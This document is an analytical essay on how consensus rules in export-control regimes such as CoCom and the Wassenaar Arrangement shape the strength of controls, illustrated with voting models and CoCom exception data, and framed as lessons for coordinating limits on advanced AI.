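# Why consensus-based technology control regimes weaken and what AI coordination should learn

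## Export controls and the bodies that coordinate them

Export controls are laws that restrict what companies and individuals may send abroad. They cover weapons and a much larger range of commercial goods, software and know-how that a foreign army could use. Since 1950 groups of states have tried to align these laws, first through a Cold War committee called CoCom and since 1996 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members. Neither body was based on a treaty, and both relied on their members to agree on what to control and then write it into their own laws.

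### Licences, lists and dual-use items

A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a technology with both civilian and military uses. A thermal camera is one example, since firefighters use it to find people in smoke, builders to find gaps in insulation, and soldiers to see at night. "Technology" here means only the information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so a government can control the drawings for a camera, or the training of a foreign engineer, as well as the camera.

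To control exports, a government needs a control list, the agreed list of items that may not leave the country without its permission. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, points out that the European Union's list identifies infrared cameras by technical specification rather than by name. One entry covers imaging cameras whose sensor is a two-dimensional grid of microbolometers (tiny elements that warm up when infrared light strikes them), if the elements respond to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres and the sensor is not rated for use in space.

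A manufacturer has to work out whether its product fits that description. If it does, the manufacturer applies for an export licence, the government's permission to make the sale. A licensing officer checks the product against the entry, considers the buyer, and grants or refuses the licence. Customs officers then compare the shipment with the paperwork. Evans expects governments to approve most applications, and prefers to think of the system as a way to let sensitive trade go ahead under supervision, with refusal available if needed.

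Some entries on a control list are broad, such as electronic equipment "specially designed for military use", and leave the hard judgements to licensing officers. Precise entries, like the one for cameras, make it clear to exporters what is controlled, but they go out of date as products improve and have to be rewritten. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, among others, that year, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer thought militarily significant. If a body cannot change its list, the list gets worse each year even if every member obeys it, because new products escape control while harmless old ones still need a licence.

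### Why one supplier's restraint is not enough

If one country refuses to sell thermal cameras to a foreign army, but a second country makes cameras just as good, the army buys from the second, and the first loses the sale without keeping cameras from the army. Even where no rival makes the product, a buyer in a third country can order it and ship it on to the army.

Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service study, notes that a lone refusal still has some effect, though a weak one, because it reduces supply and may raise the price. But the country that refuses bears the cost, which can outlast the lost order because foreign customers who come to regard a supplier as unreliable may build their own industry. The US Department of Defense concluded in 2007 that American controls had directly or indirectly helped create foreign competition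 in space technology, though some analysts dispute this. Nobody has measured the total cost well. When the Congressional Research Service surveyed the literature in 2000, estimates of the immediate loss ranged from 0.007 to 0.2 percent of US output.

Just after the Second World War, the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier of some, so it could deny them to others by itself. The Export Control Act of 1949 did not mention coordination with other countries. By 1969, with European and Japanese industry rebuilt, Congress had begun to require the president to consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere, and had made it national policy to control exports together with allies as far as possible.

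Some export controls work even when only one country adopts them. The United States restricts the export of horses for slaughter to keep Americans out of the trade, and the rule does that whatever other countries sell. But controls meant to deny someone a capability work only if every important supplier takes part.

Coordination helps partly because members make a promise and partly because they share information. Casey cites the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who argued that CoCom gave each West European government up-to-date knowledge of what the others would and would not embargo, so it could judge whether its own sacrifice had any point. But close coordination within too narrow a group makes the suppliers outside it more important, which Casey mentions only in a footnote. It also makes cheating more tempting for members, because if everyone else has stopped selling, the one remaining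 seller can set its own price.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union, its allies and communist China. It met secretly in Paris. The American government disclosed its existence only in 1953, and the committee never published its lists. At its largest, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. For some sensitive goods, a member needed the consent of all the others before making a sale. Members of the later bodies have not had this power over each other's trade.

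When the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom lost its target. Its members agreed on 16 November 1993 to end it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994 with no replacement ready. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, governments kept applying the old CoCom lists at home while they negotiated. Russia, Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995. CoCom had been set up to deny technology to these countries or their predecessors, and they now had a say in the new body's rules.

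The first full meeting of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in April 1996, broke off because the participants could not reach consensus on every issue. It resumed in July, when 33 founding states approved the basic document, and the new control lists took effect on 1 November 1996. The arrangement is named after the Dutch town where much of the negotiating took place.

Wassenaar has a vaguer aim than CoCom had. Its members try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use items, and its founding terms target no particular state. To join, a country must make or export arms or industrial equipment, follow the main non-proliferation agreements, run effective controls of its own and be accepted by every existing member. The 42 members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and Türkiye. China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled. Many governments outside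 the arrangement copy its control lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the arrangement's secretariat, called the lists "a public good" and said the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries.

Three other groups of suppliers coordinate controls on items related to weapons of mass destruction:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, equipment and technology, including dual-use items. Suppliers formed it in 1975, after India's nuclear test of the previous year, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) counts 48 participating governments, among them Russia and China.
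- The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could go into chemical or biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The Australia Group (2025) gives its growth as from 15 members to 42 countries and the European Union; neither Russia nor China belongs.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, covers missiles and drones that could deliver such weapons, above all those able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The seven large industrial democracies of the G7 founded it in 1987, and the MTCR now lists 35 members, including Russia but not China.

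These three have an easier task than CoCom had or Wassenaar has. Evans observes that most of the technology behind weapons of mass destruction sells in small quantities or not at all, so controlling it costs national economies little. Lists of conventional dual-use items, by contrast, can cover a sizeable share of a country's exports, depending on how officials read the entries. Governments therefore have more reason to resist a new entry on lasers or computers than one on nerve-agent ingredients, and a decision procedure that works well for nerve-agent ingredients may work badly for conventional dual-use items.

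### The terms used for decisions

All four current regimes work by consensus, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member objects. This is in effect unanimity, except that a member can let a proposal through by staying silent instead of voting for it.

Consensus gives every member a veto, the power to stop a decision alone, but the effect of a veto depends on which decisions it covers. A government may be able to block a change to the control list, the admission of a new member, or another government's sale of a listed item, and it may hold one of these powers without the others. Russia, for example, has used its position in three of the regimes to stop additions to their lists, but it cannot stop France or Japan from refusing an export licence.

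Whether a veto weakens or strengthens control also depends on the default, which is the outcome that applies if members fail to agree. Suppose 41 members of a regime want to control a new kind of thermal camera and one does not. If the camera stays uncontrolled until every member agrees to list it, the one objection allows the trade to continue. Now suppose the camera is already on the list, under a rule that forbids any sale to certain countries unless all members consent. In that case, a single objection blocks the sale.

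All four regimes leave licensing to national discretion, meaning that each government decides for itself whether to license a given export of a listed item. The MTCR's leaflet *Who are we and what do we do?* states that the regime "does not take export licensing decisions collectively". If two members receive the same order for a listed camera, one can approve it and the other refuse it without either breaking the rules. Governments may also add items to their national lists beyond the common ones, but by general understanding they may not leave common items out. The common list therefore sets a minimum for which items need a licence, but not for how often governments refuse one.

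A lowest-common-denominator outcome is an agreement no stronger than its least willing member will accept. Suppose most members would control every thermal camera with more than 100,000 detector elements, but one member, whose manufacturers sell many of them, will accept no threshold below 300,000. If all must consent and the majority has nothing to offer the reluctant member, the control will start at 300,000. The other members can keep their own stricter limits, but then, like a supplier acting alone, they give up sales that a competitor will make.

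This record does not establish that the consensus rule is what weakens export controls. CoCom and Wassenaar both required unanimity to change their lists, but they differed in who belonged, whether the members had a common enemy, and what one government could do about another's sales. A member with a strong commercial reason to sell might also have found a way under any voting rule.

### Two questions

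The history of these bodies raises two questions. How much did the consensus rule weaken the controls, compared with diverging interests, poor enforcement and the spread of the technology? And what can states that want common rules on advanced AI learn from this?

Those states would need some kind of international AI safety body through which to set and apply common limits or safeguards for the most capable AI systems. The body might have to decide which systems its rules cover, and revise that decision as the technology changes. It might also have to decide which tests and safeguards to require before a developer trains or releases a system, whether a particular developer may go ahead, and which states to admit.

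## How a unanimity rule affects the strength of controls

Whether a veto weakens or strengthens a control depends on the default, and an example with invented numbers makes this exact.

### Five states and one control

Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly to control thermal cameras, on a scale from 0 (no control) to 10 (a full embargo). States 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2 are each named after the level they prefer. A state likes an outcome less the further it is from that level, whether stricter or looser. It accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preferred level as the default outcome is.

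If the default is 0, cameras stay uncontrolled unless the states agree. State 2 is two steps from the default. It will accept a control of 4, which is also two steps away, but it would rather have no control than a control of 5. The other four states will accept any level on the scale, since even State 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. Under unanimity, then, no level above 4 can pass. If four votes out of five are enough, the other four can pass any level without State 2.

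Suppose the states already have a full embargo, which stays in force unless they agree to relax it. The default is then 10, and State 9's preferred level is only one step away, so it refuses any level below 8. Three of the five states want a level below 8 but cannot get it under the unanimity rule. If four votes out of five were enough, they could lower the control to 6, the lowest level State 8 accepts. Dropping the unanimity rule therefore allows a stronger control when the default is 0 and a weaker one when the default is 10.

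| State | Accepts if the default is 0 | Accepts if the default is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| State 9 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| State 8 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| State 7 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| State 6 | 0 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| State 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| All five | 0 to 4 | 8 to 10 |

If a sixth state that prefers 0 joins and the default is 0, the new state already has what it wants, so it rejects every proposal and the members adopt no control. If the default is 10, the outcome doesn't change, because State 9 still refuses to go below 8. A reluctant new member does the most harm where the default is lax, which is one argument for admitting members in stages.

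A unanimity rule preserves the default, whether strict or lax. CoCom's embargo on certain goods held unless every member agreed to an exception, while under the Wassenaar Arrangement a new product stays uncontrolled unless every member agrees to list it.

### The law of the least ambitious program

The best-known version of the pessimistic view of unanimity comes from the political scientist Arild Underdal's 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. If states can act only when all the significant parties agree, and judge a measure only on its own merits, Underdal expected them to be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This is the "law of the least ambitious program", and it describes what happens to the five states when the default is 0. Underdal assumed that states pursue their aims rationally and care only about their own gains and losses. He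 accepted that arguments, payments or pressure could sometimes change a reluctant party's position.

Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, point to a further assumption that each state goes back to deciding for itself if the talks fail. That is usually true when states negotiate a new agreement. Once they have one, failure to agree on a change often leaves the existing rule in place, so the most enthusiastic member determines the outcome instead of the least enthusiastic.

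Their clearest case is the economic sanctions on Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions. Lifting them later required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place. Unanimity also protected an ambitious arrangement in the European Union. In 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by Britain tried to limit the effects of rulings by the European Court of Justice, but they needed every government's consent to amend the treaties and did not get it.

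Even where the law applies, it sets a ceiling but does not predict the result. With a default of 0, the five states could settle anywhere from 0 to 4, and the order of voting may decide where. Suppose the proposals are 3 and 2. If the states vote on 3 first, State 2 can veto it, knowing the others will then accept 2 over nothing. If they vote on 2 first, the others can veto it, knowing State 2 will then accept 3 over nothing. Hovi and Sprinz use a two-member version of this example to show that the more ambitious program can win under unanimity.

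Written rules are also a poor guide to how bodies decide, because many that could vote evidently prefer not to. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules but 79 percent of the rules members used in practice.

### How the default creates bargaining power

Economists have studied defaults most closely in local budget votes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official who wants the largest possible budget and offers voters a take-it-or-leave-it figure. If a majority rejects it, a default budget fixed by law applies. The worse the default is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved. For example, voters who would otherwise have to close their schools will approve a budget well above the one they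 would choose.

In Oregon, for example, a school district needed its voters' approval in any year it wanted to spend more than a statutory amount, which was tied to its 1916 spending and raised by 6 percent a year. If voters refused, the district fell back to that amount, which was low in many districts and often zero. From 1987 the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's budget in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

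These were majority votes on proposals controlled by one official, unlike bargaining between states under unanimity. But the same mechanism applies in the camera example. A state that prefers level *p* and faces a lower default *d* will accept any level up to 2*p* − *d*. For State 2, the limit is 4 if the default is 0, 3 if the default is 1, and 2 if the default is 2. The more acceptable the default is to the reluctant state, the lower the level the others can get it to agree to.

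A weak first agreement can therefore prevent a stronger one. If the five states go straight from no control to 4, State 2 will accept. If they start cautiously at 2, meaning to tighten the control later, State 2 will veto every increase because it already has the level it wants.

A body can also keep consensus but reverse the default. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that lost a dispute could block the adoption of the ruling against it. The WTO's members changed this so that a ruling takes effect unless everyone agrees to reject it, which means one supporter is enough to preserve it.

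### Drift

A precise control can become stricter or laxer without a vote, because technology changes while the wording stays the same. Suppose the five states control every thermal camera with more than 300,000 detector elements. The control becomes stricter in effect if cheap cameras for inspecting buildings exceed that number, and laxer if better software lets a camera with 200,000 elements do the military job.

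Unanimity makes this drift hard to correct. At any level between 2 and 9, a stricter control is worse for State 2 and a looser one is worse for State 9, so one of them will object to any change. Suppose the states agreed on 4, but new products that escape the entry have reduced its real effect to 3. Four members want to restore it, but State 2 prefers 3 to 4 and vetoes the repair, although it accepted 4 in the original bargain. If the control instead drifts up to 5, State 9 vetoes the correction.

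All five states will agree to strengthen the control only once it has decayed to a level weaker than even State 2 wants. At a real level of 1, State 2 will accept an increase to at most 3, so the control does not return to its original strength.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described this problem in the 1980s, in work on West German federalism and the European Community that Hovi and Sprinz discuss. He argued that existing policies tend to become less suitable as circumstances change, but under unanimity a single satisfied member can keep them in place. The deadlock can end if preferences also change. For example, State 2 may want a strict control after all if it finds that its own enemies have the new cameras.

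### Why agreement is not compliance

In the example so far, the states carry out what they agree, but export controls give them a reason not to. Suppose two suppliers can each sell a listed camera to a hostile army. A supplier gains 10 if it alone sells, or 5 if both sell. If either sells, each suffers harm worth 6, because the army then has the camera.

| | B abstains | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −6, B gets 4 |
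| **A sells** | A gets 4, B gets −6 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by selling and 0 by abstaining. If B sells, A gets −1 by selling and −6 by abstaining. A does better by selling in either case, and so does B, so both sell and get −1, although both would have got 0 if they had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A unanimous vote not to sell doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table.

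The prospect of future sales can change the numbers. Suppose the suppliers expect many such orders, value later ones as much as the present one, and respond to a secret sale by both selling openly for a while. A supplier that cheats gains 4 once and then loses 1 in each round of open selling, so four rounds cancel the gain and a fifth leaves it worse off. If the camera is slightly more valuable, worth 11 to a lone seller and 5.5 to each of two, the cheating supplier gains 5 and loses only 0.5 per round, so it takes ten rounds to cancel the gain. At 12 and 6, open selling leaves the suppliers no worse off than restraint, so no punishment of this kind works, however long it lasts.

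*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) shows the same pattern in a model of two countries that cut tariffs from 100 percent and are each tempted to cheat. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues argued that a treaty's compliance record can't be judged without knowing the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties, with little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to avoid those they expect to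 break. They gave the analogy of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She goes to concerts there and in a rival district that has made no cuts, and hears about as few mistakes in both. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her own district may have switched to easier music.

Some treaties have required little of the states that signed them. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 let the superpowers' stocks of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides had planned. The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution won consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. The Washington naval agreement of the 1920s was more ambitious and set real limits on warships, but several signatories exceeded them. Oil tankers ignored limits on discharges at sea for more than two decades, but complied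 almost perfectly with a later rule on tank equipment because ports could detain ships that lacked the required certificate.

One weakness of the argument is that measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it, and Downs and colleagues call their estimates crude. Another is that the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War came with little provision for enforcement. They suggest that these treaties were less deep than they look, since the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

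Their warning is still serious for a body that works by consensus. Consensus filters out proposals that any member would find painful, so the members' compliance record will tend to look good. If the five states settle on 2, State 2 gives up nothing, so its perfect compliance is no evidence of how it would behave at 7.

A majority vote does not solve the problem either. Four states can vote for 7 over State 2's objection, but in an arrangement like Wassenaar, State 2's own officials would have to write the control into law and enforce it against State 2's own manufacturers. If they do so half-heartedly, the actual level of control will be lower than 7. How much lower depends on how many cameras State 2 makes and how the other states can respond.

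### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

The standard account of how to choose a voting rule comes from Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They ask what rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what it will vote on. That person has to balance two costs. The first is the expected cost of harmful decisions imposed by others, which falls as the number of members who must agree rises and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

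In the camera example, with a default of 0, unanimity guarantees State 2 an outcome no more than two steps from its preferred level. If four votes out of five were enough, State 2 could face a full embargo, eight steps away. Under unanimity, the burden of reaching a decision falls on the other four states, which have to bargain with State 2 and may end up with 4 or less, although none of them wants anything below 6.

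Reaching a decision becomes much harder as the rule approaches unanimity. When a proposal needs only some members' consent, the others can replace a member who demands too much. Near unanimity, no one is replaceable, so each voter has, in Buchanan and Tullock's words, "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)", and can try to claim the entire benefit of the agreement in exchange for it. Members can therefore gain by holding out, and Buchanan and Tullock think agreement in a large group would usually be almost impossible.

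They conclude that the best rule depends on what is being decided. If a decision could strip people of their property, they expect a rational person to insist on something close to unanimity and accept the delay. For routine public business, such as fire safety or mosquito control, a less demanding rule is less burdensome overall. An international body could likewise use different rules for different matters.

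One of Buchanan and Tullock's assumptions fits states badly. They assume that someone choosing a voting rule does not know which side of future votes he will be on, and so has reason to accept being outvoted occasionally in return for quicker decisions. But a government whose firms make half the world's thermal cameras already knows how it will vote on camera controls.

### The case for unanimity

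The most practical argument for unanimity is that governments can refuse to join a regime that could outvote them. States that cannot be outvoted risk little by joining, and a regime that needs every important supplier may have no other way to bring them in. States accept majority votes in some treaties, but usually with other protections.

The argument from principle is that unanimity requires everyone's consent. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock observe that a majority vote can harm the losing side just as a factory's smoke can dirty its neighbours' laundry. The losers can neither stop the harm nor claim compensation. If every member must agree, a measure passes only when nobody expects to lose by it or when those who would lose have been compensated enough to accept it. Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would depart from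 unanimity only because agreement takes time and effort to reach.

Unanimity protects only those minorities that prefer the default. When the default is a full embargo, the rule doesn't help State 2, the only member that wants to sell cameras. When the default is no control, members that feel threatened by the cameras have to accept sales they never consented to. Rae (1975) made this a general objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, arguing that doing nothing is also a policy choice, so a group that disagrees will always impose something on somebody, and a universal right of consent is logically impossible.

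For export controls, the balance depends partly on who suffers from delay. If the default is lax and the technology is dangerous, a veto endangers every state that the buyer might attack, including states outside the body. Buchanan and Tullock's calculation covers only the members.

### Ways around an objector

Underdal's law applies to measures that states judge on their own merits, so negotiators can get around it by adding something to the deal, most simply a side payment. Suppose each step on the scale is worth the same amount of money to every state. If the five move from 4 to 7, State 2 ends up three steps further from its preferred level. States 9, 8 and 7 each end up three steps closer and State 6 one step closer, a combined gain of ten steps. These four can pay State 2 the value of three steps and still gain the value of seven.

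But State 2 can see this too, and may hold out for nine. The prospect of payment also gives every member a reason to act more reluctant than it is. If State 6 pretends to prefer 2, it may be paid to accept a control it already wanted.

Linking issues works similarly, but without money. State 2 might accept a stricter entry on cameras if the others drop a plan to control its lasers. In the 1980s Britain resisted a European directive on pollution from large power plants, which needed unanimous approval. The other governments compensated Britain's allies on the issue until Britain stood alone, and it eventually gave in. Hovi and Sprinz note that such a result depends on whether an isolated government is willing to keep objecting. Linking issues can also spread disputes, since a member can block a harmless entry on cameras to get its way on something else.

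The remaining option is to go ahead without the objector, or credibly threaten to. Plurilateral controls are matching controls that some members adopt without the agreement of the rest. In 1998, Underdal revised his law to say that only pivotal parties, those without whom an agreement cannot work, have an effective veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

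Pressure applied outside a consensus procedure can change the procedure itself. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the trade disputes it took to GATT, without waiting for GATT's approval. Downs and colleagues cite scholars who credit this pressure with helping to produce the WTO's stronger dispute rules.

With export controls, though, the threat can backfire. In the game with two suppliers, suppose A announces that it will stop selling whether or not B joins. If B keeps selling, it becomes the only seller and gets 4, which is more than the 0 it would get by joining or the −1 it gets when both sell. The threat works only if the buyer has no use for B's cameras, or if staying out makes B lose more than the 4 it gains, for example because the other states stop supplying the components that B's manufacturers need.

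## Who could block what in CoCom and in Wassenaar

Any member of CoCom could block adding an item to the control list or removing one, and any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can do the same with its own list. A CoCom member could also block another member's sale of an embargoed item, which no Wassenaar member can do.

### Adding an item

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons or reactors, so most of their work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. As the US Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a member could sell goods on the strictest part of that list, List I, only if all the members approved that sale as an exception. It could sell List II goods freely up to a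 fixed quantity. For List III goods, it only had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale.

Members reviewed the lists every three or four years. A government that wanted to add an item had to propose it at least four months before a review began, and the others could reply with counterproposals. The committee then circulated a draft of everything the members had agreed so far. At that stage only two or more governments together could reopen an item, but any single government could withhold consent. The new list came into force 60 days later if the members accepted it.

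An objection kept an item off the common list, but the other members could still restrict its export themselves, and the United States kept a long list of its own. Members could also try another forum. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large-diameter steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It knew Britain would not agree in CoCom, so it obtained an embargo through NATO. Britain ignored the embargo, Italy and Japan also sold pipe, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline only a year late.

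Wassenaar works much the same way, but revises its lists every year. Its Experts Group discusses proposals, and the Plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, adopts those that no member opposes. A product without consensus stays off the common list, though here too governments can control it alone or in smaller groups. When the European Commission updated the EU's list in September 2026, it added commitments that EU governments had accepted within Wassenaar, as well as the regimes' own decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

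### Removing an item

Removing an item from CoCom's list also required every member's agreement. If one refused, the embargo on that item continued, even if all the others considered it pointless.

However, silence sometimes counted as consent. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991) describes a rule for items that had been in commercial use in the West for at least five years. A proposal to remove such an item from the list passed unless another member submitted a counterproposal. One government could still keep the item on the list, but only if it acted in time.

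In Wassenaar, too, one member's objection keeps an item on the list, but this burdens the other members less because the list is not an embargo. A government that sees no danger in the item can approve every application, so its exporters have to wait for a licence but don't lose the sale.

### Approving one sale

CoCom embargoed the sale of List I items to communist countries unless every member consented. However, the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) notes that the members had agreed to let each government license some listed goods at its own discretion. A government could also invoke its national interest and go ahead with a sale after a refusal, but a State Department official counted only about a dozen such cases in thirty years.

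The *Initial Elements*, the founding text that the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) adopted at its first Plenary, makes the decision to allow or refuse a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". It requires consensus for "all decisions in the framework of this arrangement", and separately for the admission of new members. The consensus rule does not apply to a licence for a single sale, because that is a national decision.

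| Decision | Who had to agree in CoCom | If they did not | Who must agree in Wassenaar | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item | Every member | The item stayed off the common list | Every member | The item stays off the common list |
| Remove an item | Every member | The embargo on it continued | Every member | The item still needs a licence |
| Approve one sale of a listed item | Every member, except for goods left to national discretion | The embargo forbade the sale | The exporting government alone | Other members have no vote |

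Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member can block a change to the control list or the admission of a new member, but no member can veto another's sales. Writers on export control often miss this distinction and state that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, has no veto. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, says that Wassenaar differs from CoCom in having no veto over list revisions, even though the same page notes that members decide by consensus. The error probably comes from confusing a government's freedom to license a listed item with a freedom to decide what is on the list.

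### How CoCom handled a request for an exception

Suppose that in 1977 a French company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish railway. CoCom did not deal with companies, so the company first had to apply to the French government. If the government supported the sale, its delegation submitted a request to CoCom in Paris with details of the computer, the buyer and the intended use.

Every other member then reviewed the request at home. In Washington, the State Department passed it to a working group that also included officials from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with advice from the CIA. The group considered what the computer could do, who would use it, and whether Poland could buy an equivalent outside CoCom. If the departments couldn't agree, the request went up to a committee of deputy assistant secretaries and, if necessary, to the assistant secretaries. Smaller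 governments often lacked technical experts and asked their industries for advice. Officials removed confidential details first, but the practice still raised suspicions that companies were learning about their rivals' deals.

The delegates met once a week in Paris to consider requests. Each government could approve a request in full, approve it in part, or refuse it. CoCom's procedures called for a decision within 18 days. If the members hadn't decided by then, they automatically rescheduled the case for two weeks later, and after that the French delegation could ask for further one-week extensions. The company could make that one sale if everyone agreed, but a single refusal kept the embargo in place.

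The sales CoCom approved in this way rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Raanan puts the approved exceptions of 1971 to 1975 at $590 million, less than 1 percent of the members' exports to the embargoed countries. By the mid-1970s, computers made up more than half of the approved value.

Refusals were rare, as the Office of Technology Assessment's figures show:

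| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Over the four years, the members refused 101 of 5,322 requests, or about 2 percent. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. It was also the largest applicant, making 39 to 44 percent of requests each year and receiving nearly half of approvals in most years of the 1970s. This was partly because American companies led the world in computers, which were among the most common entries on the list.

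CoCom's consensus rule let any member veto another's sale, so Luxembourg had the same formal power over an American sale as the United States had over a French one. In practice, almost all the vetoes were American, and between 1974 and 1977 the members did not refuse a single American request.

### What a veto can do without a refusal

A refusal rate of 2 percent might mean that the veto over sales hardly mattered, that governments had learned which requests to avoid, or that the veto had effects that don't show up in a count of refusals.

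One of these was delay. When the figures were compiled, the members had not decided 176 of the requests from 1977, nearly six times as many as they had refused. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed the United States for most of the delays. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 76 requests that other members submitted in 1977. It found that the American delegation withheld its opinion more often than the others, and for longer. The delegation often could not explain why, and some of the officials responsible did not know there was a deadline.

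Missing the deadline carried no penalty, because a sale remained forbidden without unanimous consent. France could press for an answer after 18 days, but that might only turn a delay into a refusal. If silence had counted as consent, the same delays in Washington would have let sales through by accident.

Customers could lose patience during a delay, so many Europeans suspected that the Americans were stalling to help their own exporters. French officials claimed that members in general objected to a rival's sale until they had developed the same product themselves. The 1987 panel looked for evidence that the United States had abused the process for commercial gain and found none. An overloaded bureaucracy is enough to explain the delays, which also hurt American exporters. According to a presidential task force, the need for CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most of the American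 exporters' cases.

The veto could also end a sale without a formal refusal. In 1976, governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. Refused and withdrawn requests together made up 7 percent of the year's cases but 47 percent of their value. Nearly all of the withdrawn value came from members other than the United States. Refused and withdrawn requests fell to 9 percent of total value in 1977, so one or two large deals may explain the 1976 figure, and governments may have withdrawn some requests for commercial reasons. Even so, a count of refusals doesn't show how much trade was affected, because it counts a large power station and a small computer equally.

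A West German plan to build a nuclear power station at Kaliningrad for the Soviet Union shows how hard it is to tell why a sale failed. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975 because the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspections of its nuclear facilities. In March 1976 the West German government abandoned the $600 million project, citing a disagreement with Moscow over supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many observers suspected that the American objection was the real cause. German officials disagreed about whether CoCom had given its final approval.

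Requests that nobody submitted are even harder to count. CoCom kept its decisions secret and had no easily searchable file of precedents, so companies could not easily find out what members were likely to approve, and some never applied. Governments also held back cases they expected to lose, though this did not always end the sale. Sometimes they settled the matter directly with other governments, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, and sometimes they sold without asking.

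CoCom members could also use the veto to bargain. They could attach conditions to a sale, such as limits on who used the equipment and for what, or ask the exporter to supply a less powerful model. If the Polish railway received a slower computer than it had ordered, CoCom recorded an approval, even though the veto had changed what Poland got.

How often the members refused also depended on politics. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the others to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union. It had a strong hand because every exception already needed its consent. Adding new controls was much harder, because every other member had to agree. The United States proposed an embargo on large industrial projects after the invasion and later, when Poland imposed martial law, asked for oil and gas equipment to go on the list. The National Academies panel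 observed that the allies usually resisted such initiatives.

### What Wassenaar has instead of a veto over sales

Wassenaar's members cannot block each other's sales, but they have agreed to report some of them, and how much they report depends on how sensitive the item is. The first tier is the complete dual-use list, and the second is the sensitive items on that list. The second tier includes a small group of very sensitive items, for which governments promise "extreme vigilance" under their own national rules.

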